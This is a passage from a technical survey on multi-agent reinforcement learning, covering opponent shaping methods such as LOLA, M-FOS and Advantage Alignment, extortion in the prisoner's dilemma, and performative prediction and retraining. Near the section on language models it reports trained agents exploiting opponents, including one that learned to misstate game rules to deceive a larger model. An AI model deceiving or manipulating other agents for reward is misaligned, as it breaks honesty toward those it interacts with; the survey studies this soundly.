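2. With rock and paper in the store, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the best response is scissors.
3. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response earns more than zero, and the process stops.

PSRO is guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium only if it computes every equilibrium and best response exactly, which is impossible in a large game. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, instead used a league, which *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes as a growing collection of diverse agents that train by playing one another. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analysed the results of matches between 888 policies from the league and found that cycles were most common among policies from the middle of training.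 This fits an earlier hypothesis that beginners can improve in ways that help against everyone, that competent players differ in style, and that these differences matter less once players have nearly perfected the game.

An agent in a league still learns to beat a given set of opponents, without considering how its play will affect what they learn next. In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game this is fairly safe, because an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, learning or not. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, agents that ignore their influence on each other end up defecting permanently, as the players who minimised external regret did.

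### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed that an agent should take its opponent's next learning step into account. Their method, LOLA, began a line of research known as opponent shaping. Let $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$ be the two agents' expected returns. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and moves its parameters in the direction that raises its own return, so agent 2's next step would be

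$$\Delta\theta^2=\eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

where $\eta$ is its learning rate. The LOLA agent tries to maximise its return after that step, $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)\approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)+(\Delta\theta^2)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

The last term is what agent 1 gains or loses from the opponent's learning. Since $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, agent 1 can change it. Foerster and colleagues substitute the formula for the step and differentiate with respect to $\theta^1$, treating the factor $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ as a constant for simplicity. With $\delta$ as agent 1's own learning rate, its update is

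$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1+\delta\eta\,\bigl(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\bigr)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second combines how much agent 1 would benefit from each change in the opponent's parameters with how much agent 1 can alter the opponent's incentive to make that change.

A small invented example shows the second term at work. In the prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues use, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. If it cooperated in the last round, agent 1 returns the favour with probability $p$, and otherwise agent 1 defects. Their average rewards per round are then

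$$V^1=(2-p)\,y-2,\qquad V^2=(2p-1)\,y-2$$

A naive agent 1 would return fewer favours, because the derivative of $V^1$ with respect to $p$ is $-y$. But agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if $p$ is above one half. LOLA adds $2\eta(2-p)$ to the derivative, where $\eta$ is agent 2's assumed learning rate. At $p=0.4$ and $y=0.5$, the total is $-0.5+3.2\eta$, so the LOLA agent returns more favours if $\eta$ is above about 0.16. Shaping works here because agent 1 can make its moves depend on what agent 2 has done; if it didn't, the term LOLA adds would be zero.

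Foerster and colleagues gave each agent five parameters, which set its probability of cooperating at the start and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the score for permanent defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81% of their play matched tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs averaged −1.17.

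A LOLA agent paired with a naive learner earned −1.28, while the naive learner earned −1.54. Switching from naive learning to LOLA therefore raised an agent's reward from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. A more elaborate learner, which assumed that its opponent was using LOLA, earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that another LOLA agent earned.

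### LOLA's faults and its successors

A LOLA agent needs the opponent's parameters, rewards and learning rate to compute its update. Foerster and colleagues estimated the parameters from the opponent's moves in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent pick up red and blue coins on a grid. Each agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes and loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. LOLA agents with full access took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for those using estimated parameters.

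LOLA is also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. LOLA's extra term can also push two agents away from a stable outcome they have already reached. COLA looks for mutually consistent updates, in which each agent's assumption about the other's step is correct. *LOQA* (2024) lists two other fixes. Stable opponent shaping mixes LOLA with a more cautious rule that has convergence guarantees, and POLA, introduced in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), replaces LOLA's step with one based on the proximal point method from optimisation.

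Unlike these repairs, Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) makes the agent look much further ahead. It treats the whole course of the opponent's learning as one long game. In this game, the state is both agents' parameters, each move is the agent's choice of its next policy, and each reward is the return from a full episode of the original game. If the opponent's learning rule stays fixed, this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the agent needs no derivatives of the opponent's update. A successor, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network whose memory lasts from one episode to the next, so the agent can watch the opponent learn.

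Meulemans and colleagues found that such methods can misjudge how much influence an action has. Most learners update on a batch of $B$ games at once. A single action in one game therefore changes the opponent's update by only about $1/B$ as much, but the changed opponent then plays in all $B$ games. Their algorithm, COALA-PG, adds up the later effects across the whole batch. By their analysis, the M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the current episode. When they trained the same kind of network with both rules in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with one another and M-FOS agents defected. (M-FOS agents had cooperated in earlier experiments with simpler policies and exact returns.)

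### Active Markov games

However many updates a shaping agent plans for, it may stop short of the point where its opponent settles. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, consider the limit instead. Their active Markov game adds two things to an ordinary game with several agents: the set of policy parameters each agent can have, and an update function for each agent,

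$$\mathcal{U}^i(\theta^i_{t+1}\mid\theta^i_t,\tau^i_t)$$

This gives the probability that agent $i$'s parameters become $\theta^i_{t+1}$, given its current parameters and its latest experience $\tau^i_t$, which consists of the state, all agents' actions, agent $i$'s reward and the next state. Other agents influence agent $i$'s learning through their actions, which are part of that experience.

The agents' policies need not settle on fixed values; the rock-paper-scissors player in self-play repeats itself every three versions. Kim and colleagues therefore describe the long run by a stationary $k$-periodic distribution, $\mu_k(s,\boldsymbol\theta\mid\ell)$, where $\boldsymbol\theta$ stands for all the agents' parameters. It gives the probability of finding the game in state $s$ with parameters $\boldsymbol\theta$ at position $\ell$ in a cycle of $k$ steps. This probability can differ between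 positions and may depend on where the game began, but it is the same in every cycle. If $k=1$, the distribution doesn't change. Letting $k$ grow without limit covers behaviour that never repeats.

Each agent maximises its average reward per step over an infinite future:

$$\rho^i=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}R^i(s_t,\boldsymbol a_t)\Bigr]=\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\sum_{s,\boldsymbol\theta}\mu_k(s,\boldsymbol\theta\mid\ell)\sum_{\boldsymbol a}\pi(\boldsymbol a|s;\boldsymbol\theta)\,R^i(s,\boldsymbol a)$$

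Rewards during the learning period have no effect on this average, so the agent has every reason to influence where the others end up, however long that takes. An active equilibrium is a set of policies and update functions from which no agent can raise its average by changing its own. If $\omega^i$ stands for agent $i$'s parameters and update function together, and a star marks the equilibrium, then

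$$\rho^i(s,\omega^i_*,\omega^{-i}_*)\ \ge\ \rho^i(s,\omega^i,\omega^{-i}_*)$$

for every agent $i$, state $s$ and alternative $\omega^i$. (The superscript $-i$ means everyone except $i$.) A Nash equilibrium in fixed policies is the special case where $k=1$ and the update functions leave every policy as it is.

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) compare the two concepts in *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria*, using three small games. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. The second is Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. They get 2 and 1 if they agree on Bach, 1 and 2 if they agree on Stravinsky, and nothing if they disagree. In odd rounds of the third game, each player gets 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B. These payoffs swap in even rounds.

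| Game | Nash equilibria in fixed policies | An active equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 each | −1 each |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2/3 each | 1.5 each, by taking turns |
| Alternating game | 1.5 each | 2 each, by switching every round |

(For the alternating game, the paper prints 2/3 in place of 1.5, but its own payoffs average 1.5.)

The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of active equilibria. The update function that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is tit-for-tat, which a player who remembers one round could follow without updating anything. Game theorists already count mutual tit-for-tat among the Nash equilibria of the infinitely repeated game. Kim and colleagues discuss a finite game, but if the players know which round is the last, either can gain by defecting in it. The advantage therefore comes mainly from letting behaviour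 depend on the past. An active equilibrium can also be a bad outcome, since two agents that always defect and never update are in one.

The agents' long-run behavior may also depend on where they start. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and colleagues remove this dependence by adding noise to every update function and letting it fade over time. The long-run distribution is then unique if every combination of state and parameters can be reached from every other. An opponent that never forgives a betrayal would violate this condition, much as permanent wear breaks ergodicity.

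### FURTHER

Kim and colleagues built a two-part algorithm, FURTHER, on this framework. Searching over update functions is too difficult in practice, so FURTHER learns one fixed policy that takes the other agents' learning into account.

The first part of FURTHER infers the other agents' current policies and summarises them in a short list of numbers, $\hat z$. An encoder network computes the next $\hat z$ from the previous one and the agent's latest experience, approximating the others' unknown update functions. A decoder network predicts the others' actions from $\hat z$ and the state. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises abrupt changes in $\hat z$. FURTHER needs to observe the others' actions, but not their parameters, gradients or rewards.

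The second part learns values and a policy. Total reward over an infinite future would be infinite, so it measures how far rewards exceed or fall short of the long-run average $\rho^i$:

$$v^i(s,\boldsymbol\theta^{-i})=\mathbb{E}\bigl[R^i(s,\boldsymbol a)-\rho^i+v^i(s',\boldsymbol\theta'^{-i})\bigr]$$

The last term contains the others' parameters after their next update, $\boldsymbol\theta'^{-i}$, so an action that lowers the immediate reward can still have a high value if it changes the others' policies in a way that benefits the agent. FURTHER substitutes the next $\hat z$ for $\boldsymbol\theta'^{-i}$.

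Kim and colleagues compared FURTHER with two main baselines. LILI also models how other agents learn but maximises discounted return, while MASAC treats other agents' policies as fixed. Each experiment had 20 runs.

In Bach or Stravinsky, the agent faced a simple learner that at first preferred Stravinsky. FURTHER always reached Bach, the agent's preferred outcome, with a reward of 2. It kept choosing Bach and earned nothing until the opponent switched. LILI often ended up with Stravinsky and a reward of 1, partly because it discounts future rewards. Waiting $n$ rounds for the opponent to switch is then worthwhile only if $2\gamma^n>1$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ means at most 68 rounds. Raising the discount factor didn't help, because LILI's learning became unstable as $\gamma$ approached 1.

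In a game where the two agents' interests coincided, FURTHER consistently found the better of two equilibria when both agents used it, while the baselines sometimes found the worse one under the same condition. In RoboSumo, where two simulated four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring, FURTHER won 60.6% of matches against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC. A version of FURTHER for large groups also outperformed the corresponding version of LILI in a battle between two teams of 25 agents.

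The RoboSumo margins are modest, and the gap between them suggests that modelling the opponent's learning protected LILI only a little. The patience that helped in Bach or Stravinsky could also be a weakness because, as in the machine example, an infinite average ignores reward lost while waiting. Kim and colleagues note that the objective does not favour faster convergence, though FURTHER's value function does account for rewards along the way.

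### Cooperation or extortion

An agent that can shape its opponent need not use this ability to bring about cooperation. In the example with $V^1$ and $V^2$ above, agent 2 learns to cooperate all the time if $p$ is anything above one half. After that, the rewards depend on how often agent 1 returns the favour:

| $p$ | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
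| 0 (agent 2 learns to defect) | −2 | −2 |

At $p=0.6$, agent 2 is slightly better off than under mutual defection, and agent 1 keeps most of the benefit. Game theorists call such a policy extortion. It earns more than tit-for-tat against a naive learner, so an agent that looks far enough ahead has a reason to adopt it.

Meulemans and colleagues found that agents trained to shape naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to extort them, even if the agents began by always defecting. When two such extortioners then trained against each other, both became cooperative. This may be because extortioners at first fail to sustain cooperation with each other. If both start by cooperating, and each returns the other's cooperation with probability 0.6 and otherwise defects, the chance that a given agent cooperates falls to 0.36 after two rounds and below 0.01 after ten. Two extortioners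 therefore do nearly as badly as two defectors, and each can do better by giving the other more reason to cooperate.

They explain LOLA's success in a similar way. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner, an assumption that favours extortion, but it starts that model from the real opponent's current policy. With one step of look-ahead, the modelled opponent stays close to the real one, which is also trying to shape the agent's learning, and the agents learn to cooperate. With 20 steps, the modelled opponent becomes fully naive, and both agents learn to extort and earn little. Looking further ahead can therefore lead to worse results if the model of the opponent is wrong.

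Learning-aware agents, which take the others' learning into account, also learned to cooperate if their group included naive learners, but otherwise kept defecting against each other. With naive learners present, an agent earns more reward by switching from defection to extortion. Extortion then stops being rewarding against other learning-aware agents, which leads them to cooperate.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) obtained the same result without separate naive learners. Their agents were sequence models, networks that read the whole record of the current game. Each game was 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of the agents' opponents were other learning agents, and the rest followed simple fixed rules drawn at random. Nobody told the agents who they were facing, so they had to work it out during the game and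 adapt.

This adaptation made them open to extortion: when Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. When two of these extortioners were trained against each other, they became cooperative, as did agents trained on the full mixture of opponents. Agents learned to defect if they knew their opponent's identity from the start or never met the random players. In this setting, an agent can be a naive learner within a game and a shaper across games, and ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to produce cooperation.

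Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, let a network learn the update rule. After each match of 20 rounds, their method, DUOS, uses the agent's own record and payoffs to adjust its policy. By the end of 50 matches, a naive opponent cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in only 16.4%. Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS's final policy fixed from the start, the naive opponent cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so the changes in DUOS's policy over time had shaped the opponent's behavior.

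In a tournament of shaping methods, DUOS had the highest average score over five games, 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of SHAPER at 0.71. Self-play made up 40% of DUOS's training, which may help explain why it cooperated with copies of itself. SHAPER and M-FOS had trained only against naive learners. In Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, they did not swerve even against their own copies. Lee and colleagues left two methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, out of the tournament because they could not reproduce the published results. In the Coin Game, the rule DUOS found was practically the same as ordinary naive learning.

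### Language models that shape one another

LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted M-FOS and SHAPER instead. They trained two copies of a small, two-billion-parameter model, a shaper and its opponent, to play simple games by choosing a single word each round. The opponent updated its weights after every 20-round episode, and the shaper updated only after every five episodes. The shaper's prompt contained a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which the shaper could use to notice the opponent's learning.

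| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent ended up with much less than the 1.00 it could have had by always defecting. This goes beyond the extortion described above, which leaves the victim a reason to cooperate. The shaper first cooperated enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly withdrew its own cooperation. Perhaps the opponent by then defected too rarely to discover that defecting would earn it a higher reward. The extra information in the shaper's prompt was not enough by itself to produce these results.

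In the stag hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone. The shaper and its opponent have the same interest in this game, and shaping helped both. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the shaper's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation. Both models then cooperated, and the opponent earned 2.86. Giving the shaper the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well. The shaper cooperated, but the opponent learned to defect against it.

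Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, aimed for agents that cooperate without being exploitable. They used Advantage Alignment, which changes how the agent scores its own actions. An action's advantage, $A_t$, is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

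$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Bigl(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Bigr)A^2_t$$

The sum in brackets measures how well agent 1 has done recently, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. Suppose an action takes half a point from agent 1 and a full point from agent 2, and $\beta\gamma=1$. If the sum is −2 because agent 2 has been greedy, the action scores $-0.5+(-2)(-1)=1.5$, and training reinforces it. If the sum is +2, the same action scores −2.5. Agent 1 learns to punish greed and repay kindness, even when doing so lowers its own reward. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for more than two agents, which sums the last term over all the other agents.

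When Piche and colleagues trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, every model they tested became greedy, including models that had started out fairly cooperative. Their most demanding test was a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them. Each player knows only half of the information that determines which player the coins are worth more to. The table gives average rewards per round for versions of a seven-billion-parameter model.

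| First player | Second player | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | Trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Trained on the sum of rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

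Agents trained on the sum of rewards cooperated best but were also the easiest to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gained somewhat less from cooperation but were harder to exploit, and they exploited players who never retaliate to some extent.

Piche and colleagues also trained new agents to exploit fixed opponents. The new agent trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with little reasoning, learned to misstate the rules, for instance by insisting that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted its proposals. When the opponent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the best strategy the new agent found was to cooperate.

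Like AlphaStar's league, Piche and colleagues' training included matches against earlier versions of the agent. In one of the three games, removing these versions made the agents return to greedy play. But when Piche and colleagues kept the earlier versions and removed the shaping term, the agents became greedy in every run. The shaping term produced the cooperation, and the earlier versions made training more stable.

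The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight runs still produced greedy agents, and the same settings failed completely on a model from another family. Each agent also needs the other's advantage estimates during training, which a competitor would be unlikely to share, although the trained agent can play without them.

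## What can be guaranteed when the environment responds to each deployed policy?

An agent that shapes its opponents needs some idea of how they learn, but the operator of a recommender system rarely knows how each of its millions of users adapts to a change of policy. A simpler model leaves out the learning and assumes that each policy produces its own environment according to a fixed but unknown rule.

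Researchers first studied this model for predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the idea to policies. In its model, deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an MDP $M(\pi)$ whose transition probabilities $P_\pi$ and rewards $r_\pi$ depend on $\pi$, while the states and actions stay the same. The whole policy, rather than a single action, immediately sets the task variable $z$.

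### Stable and optimal policies

Let $V^{\pi}_{\pi'}$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the environment that $\pi'$ produces. A policy $\pi_S$ is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more in the environment that $\pi_S$ produces. A policy $\pi_P$ is performatively optimal if it earns the most when each policy faces its own environment:

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi_S},\qquad \pi_P\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi}$$

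Stability compares policies in the way external regret does, and optimality in the way policy regret does.

Mandal and colleagues show the difference with an MDP that has one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, the rewards are

$$r(a)=\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta,\qquad r(b)=\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta$$

where $\epsilon$ is a positive number below 1/4. Whenever $\theta$ is above zero, $b$ earns more than $a$, so a learner that takes the rewards as given will switch to $b$ entirely. At $\theta=0$ both actions earn 1/2, and the learner has no reason to change. Always choosing $b$ is therefore stable, and it earns 1/2 per step. In general, the policy earns

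$$\theta\bigl(\tfrac12-\epsilon\theta\bigr)+(1-\theta)\bigl(\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta\bigr)=\tfrac12+\epsilon\theta(1-2\theta)$$

This is highest at $\theta=1/4$, where it equals $1/2+\epsilon/8$. The optimal policy is not stable, because $b$ earns $\epsilon/2$ more than $a$ in the environment that policy produces. A learner that stopped choosing $a$ because of this difference would lose the extra reward.

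The loss can be much larger. Suppose the wear in RoboToy levels off, so that a robot that always runs ends up with motors at half strength. Running then earns 5 a day and walking earns 4, compared with 10 and 8 with unworn motors. Running earns 25% more than walking in both environments, and in any environment between them, so always running is the only stable policy. It earns 5 a day, while always walking earns 8.

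In prediction, the optimal model may even be less well calibrated than the stable one. Perdomo and colleagues consider coins whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5, and other coins favour tails in the same way. The stable model forecasts heads with probability 0.75, which matches how often heads comes up. The optimal model forecasts 0.83, although heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its overconfident forecasts make the coin more predictable, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.188 to 0.183.

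### Repeated retraining

The usual response to a changing environment is to collect new data, find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, and repeat. If this process settles, it settles on a stable policy, meaning one that is optimal for the environment that results from deploying it. In the RoboToy variant, a robot that starts by walking switches to running because running would earn more reward, and it never switches back because running remains the better policy.

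Repeated retraining doesn't always settle. In an example from *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome produces the predictions 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and no single prediction is stable.

Mandal and colleagues exclude such jumps with a sensitivity assumption. They describe a policy by its occupancy $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. If two policies have occupancies $d$ and $d'$, their environments may differ only in proportion:

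$$\|r_d-r_{d'}\|_2\le\epsilon_r\|d-d'\|_2,\qquad \|P_d-P_{d'}\|_2\le\epsilon_p\|d-d'\|_2$$

This guarantees that a stable policy exists, but retraining may still fail to reach it. When two actions earn nearly the same, a tiny change in the rewards can switch the best policy from one to the other. Mandal and colleagues therefore add a penalty, or regulariser, and have each round of retraining maximise

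$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|_2^2$$

over the occupancies that the current transition probabilities allow. The penalty favours spreading visits evenly over states and actions. It also makes the solution change smoothly. If the transition probabilities stay the same, a change in the rewards moves the solution by at most the size of the change divided by $\lambda$.

The one-state example shows the effect. With a discount factor of zero, the occupancies are just $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, and each round of retraining sets

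$$\theta_{t+1}=\tfrac12-\frac{\epsilon}{\lambda}\,\theta_t$$

or zero if this is negative. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable value by $\epsilon/\lambda$, so retraining converges if $\lambda$ is larger than $\epsilon$. (The figures below are calculations from the example, not results from the paper.)

| $\lambda$ | Successive values of $\theta$ | Final $\theta$ | Reward per step |
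|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon/2$ | 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, … | none | alternates |
| $2\epsilon$ | 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, … | 0.333 | $1/2+\epsilon/9$ |
| $100\epsilon$ | 0, 0.5, 0.495, … | 0.495 | $1/2+0.005\epsilon$ |

A moderate penalty happens to help here because it pushes the policy towards action $a$, which the optimal policy also uses. With a heavy penalty, the policy chooses actions almost uniformly at random, whatever the rewards are.

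### How much regularisation the guarantee needs

In a full MDP, the policy also affects the transition probabilities, and therefore which occupancies are possible. This makes convergence harder to guarantee. With $S$ states, Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable solution of the regularised problem if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

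For 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.01, the right-hand side is about 1.97 million. Discounted visits sum to 10, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the reward part of the objective is at most 10. With four actions per state and fixed transition probabilities, setting every reward to zero would change the occupancies by only about three millionths of a visit. The guarantee therefore covers problems in which reward hardly affects the solution. To use $\lambda=1$, both sensitivities would have to be below about five billionths.

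Mandal and colleagues also show that, for some $\lambda$, the regularised solution is approximately stable in the original problem. But with the same numbers, ignoring a constant factor, their bound on the remaining gap is about 3.5 million, although no policy can earn more than 10. They expect a more careful analysis would improve these bounds.

Their experiments used far smaller penalties. In a grid world, one agent chose the direction of each move, and others could override it by giving up a small amount of reward. The first agent retrained repeatedly while the others adapted to its latest policy. With $\lambda=1$, retraining converged when the others responded smoothly but not at the sharpest response tested. With a smoother response, it converged only if $\lambda$ was large enough, and it converged faster as $\lambda$ increased. The experiments support the idea that regularisation stabilises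 retraining, but the theorem doesn't explain why such small penalties were enough.

A strong penalty can make predictions less accurate but still preserve their ranking. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with high predictions. Suppose the actual watch time equals the video's quality plus twice the prediction. If the first prediction is zero, retraining produces predictions of 1, 3, 7 and 15 times the quality, and they keep growing. The only stable prediction is minus the quality, which ranks the videos in reverse order. If a penalty shrinks each new prediction to a fifth of the observed watch time, retraining settles at a third of the quality. These predictions are much too low, but they rank the videos correctly.

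This works because the feedback is linear and equally strong for every video. If it were stronger for some videos, they would rank too high. A policy is also harder to recover than a ranking, because an agent that ignored the size of the penalised occupancies and always took the action with the largest one would be deploying a different policy and would face a different environment.

### Environments that adjust gradually

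Users seldom change their habits overnight. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, therefore let the new MDP depend on the previous one as well as on the policy:

$$P_t=\mathcal P(\pi_t,P_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad r_t=\mathcal R(\pi_t,P_{t-1},r_{t-1})$$

These guarantees assume that the influence of the past fades. If the agent keeps deploying the same policy, two environments that start out different become more alike every round and approach the same limit. Stability is then defined with respect to this limit. The assumption excludes permanent wear, because a worn robot and a new one that walk the same way from now on will never have equally good motors.

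Retraining every round can be wasteful when adjustment is slow. If users move 15% of the remaining way towards their eventual response each round, they have completed only 39% of the adjustment after three rounds. Delayed retraining instead keeps the same policy for several rounds and trains only on data from the last of them. When the environment depends only weakly on the policy, this method needs a smaller $\lambda$ than retraining every round.

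Delayed retraining discards the data from earlier rounds. Rank and colleagues' own method, mixed delayed repeated retraining, pools data from all the rounds since the last update but takes more from recent ones. If each of three rounds contributes 1.1 times as much as the one before, their shares are 30%, 33% and 37%. Older data are less accurate, but this matters less when the environment changes slowly, so that is when pooling most reduces the data needed from each round.

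In a version of the grid world, the mixed method settled fastest, whether the other agent moved 50% or 15% of the way towards its new response each round. Rank and colleagues measured how far each policy was from the last ten policies of the same run, so the comparison shows how quickly the methods settled but not how good their final policies were. The experiments used $\lambda=0.1$, again far below what the theory would suggest.

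### Searching for the optimal policy

Retraining ignores how the environment would respond to the next policy, so it isn't guaranteed to find the optimal one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents an algorithm that measures the response directly. It creates two versions of the current policy, one changed slightly in a random direction and the other changed by the same amount in the opposite direction, and estimates the return of each in the environment that version produces. The difference between the returns includes the effect of the environment's response. The algorithm averages over many directions to estimate which way to change the policy, then takes a small step that way.

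In the one-state example, this method would notice that increasing $\theta$ from zero raises the reward, although $a$ never earns more than $b$. Such a search could normally stop at a policy that is only better than its near neighbours. Chen and Huang give conditions under which this can't happen:

- The environment responds in proportion to changes in the policy, and the rate of response also varies smoothly.
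- Every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency.
- The regulariser is strong enough to outweigh the environment's response.

Their main regulariser rewards the policy for being random, so the guarantee concerns the optimal policy for this modified return, not for reward alone.

The last condition is very strict. By their formula, with 10 states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, a value of $\lambda$ can satisfy it only if the sensitivity of the transition probabilities is below about 0.0000007. This is true even if the rewards don't respond to the policy and the agent visits every state equally often. Raising $\lambda$ eventually stops helping because the reward for randomness also depends on which states the agent visits, so the environment's response affects it.

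The search also needs many policy evaluations. Their number grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. Each evaluation means deploying a policy and waiting for the environment to respond, which is easy in a simulator, but a company would have to do it on its customers. In a simulation with $\lambda=0.5$, the method reached higher returns than repeated retraining, whether or not the return included the regulariser.

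Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, suggest reducing the number of trials in prediction by first estimating a model of how the data respond to deployment, then choosing the best prediction rule according to that model. They prove that this needs much less data than trial and error when the response shifts the data linearly. The gain depends on choosing the right form for the response.

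### Mixtures of models

Weak influence on the environment is nearly necessary for finding a single stable model efficiently. With a well-behaved loss, retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most a factor $\rho$, which grows with the strength of the environment's response. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if $\rho$ is below 1. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan et al., 2026) shows that when $\rho$ is just above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, which probably has no efficient algorithm.

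Real responses can also be abrupt, which no sensitivity assumption covers. For example, schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can make a large difference to a student.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the learner choose at random among several models. The population responds to the model drawn, not to the mixture as a whole. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. External regret is based on the same comparison, so the models that a learning algorithm produces over $T$ rounds form a nearly stable mixture if the algorithm's external regret grows more slowly than $T$. Ordinary gradient descent has this property for any convex loss, with no assumption about how people respond.

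In the example where retraining alternated between 0 and 1, training on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one makes the predictions converge to 1/2, which is also the optimal prediction here. Starting at 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on.

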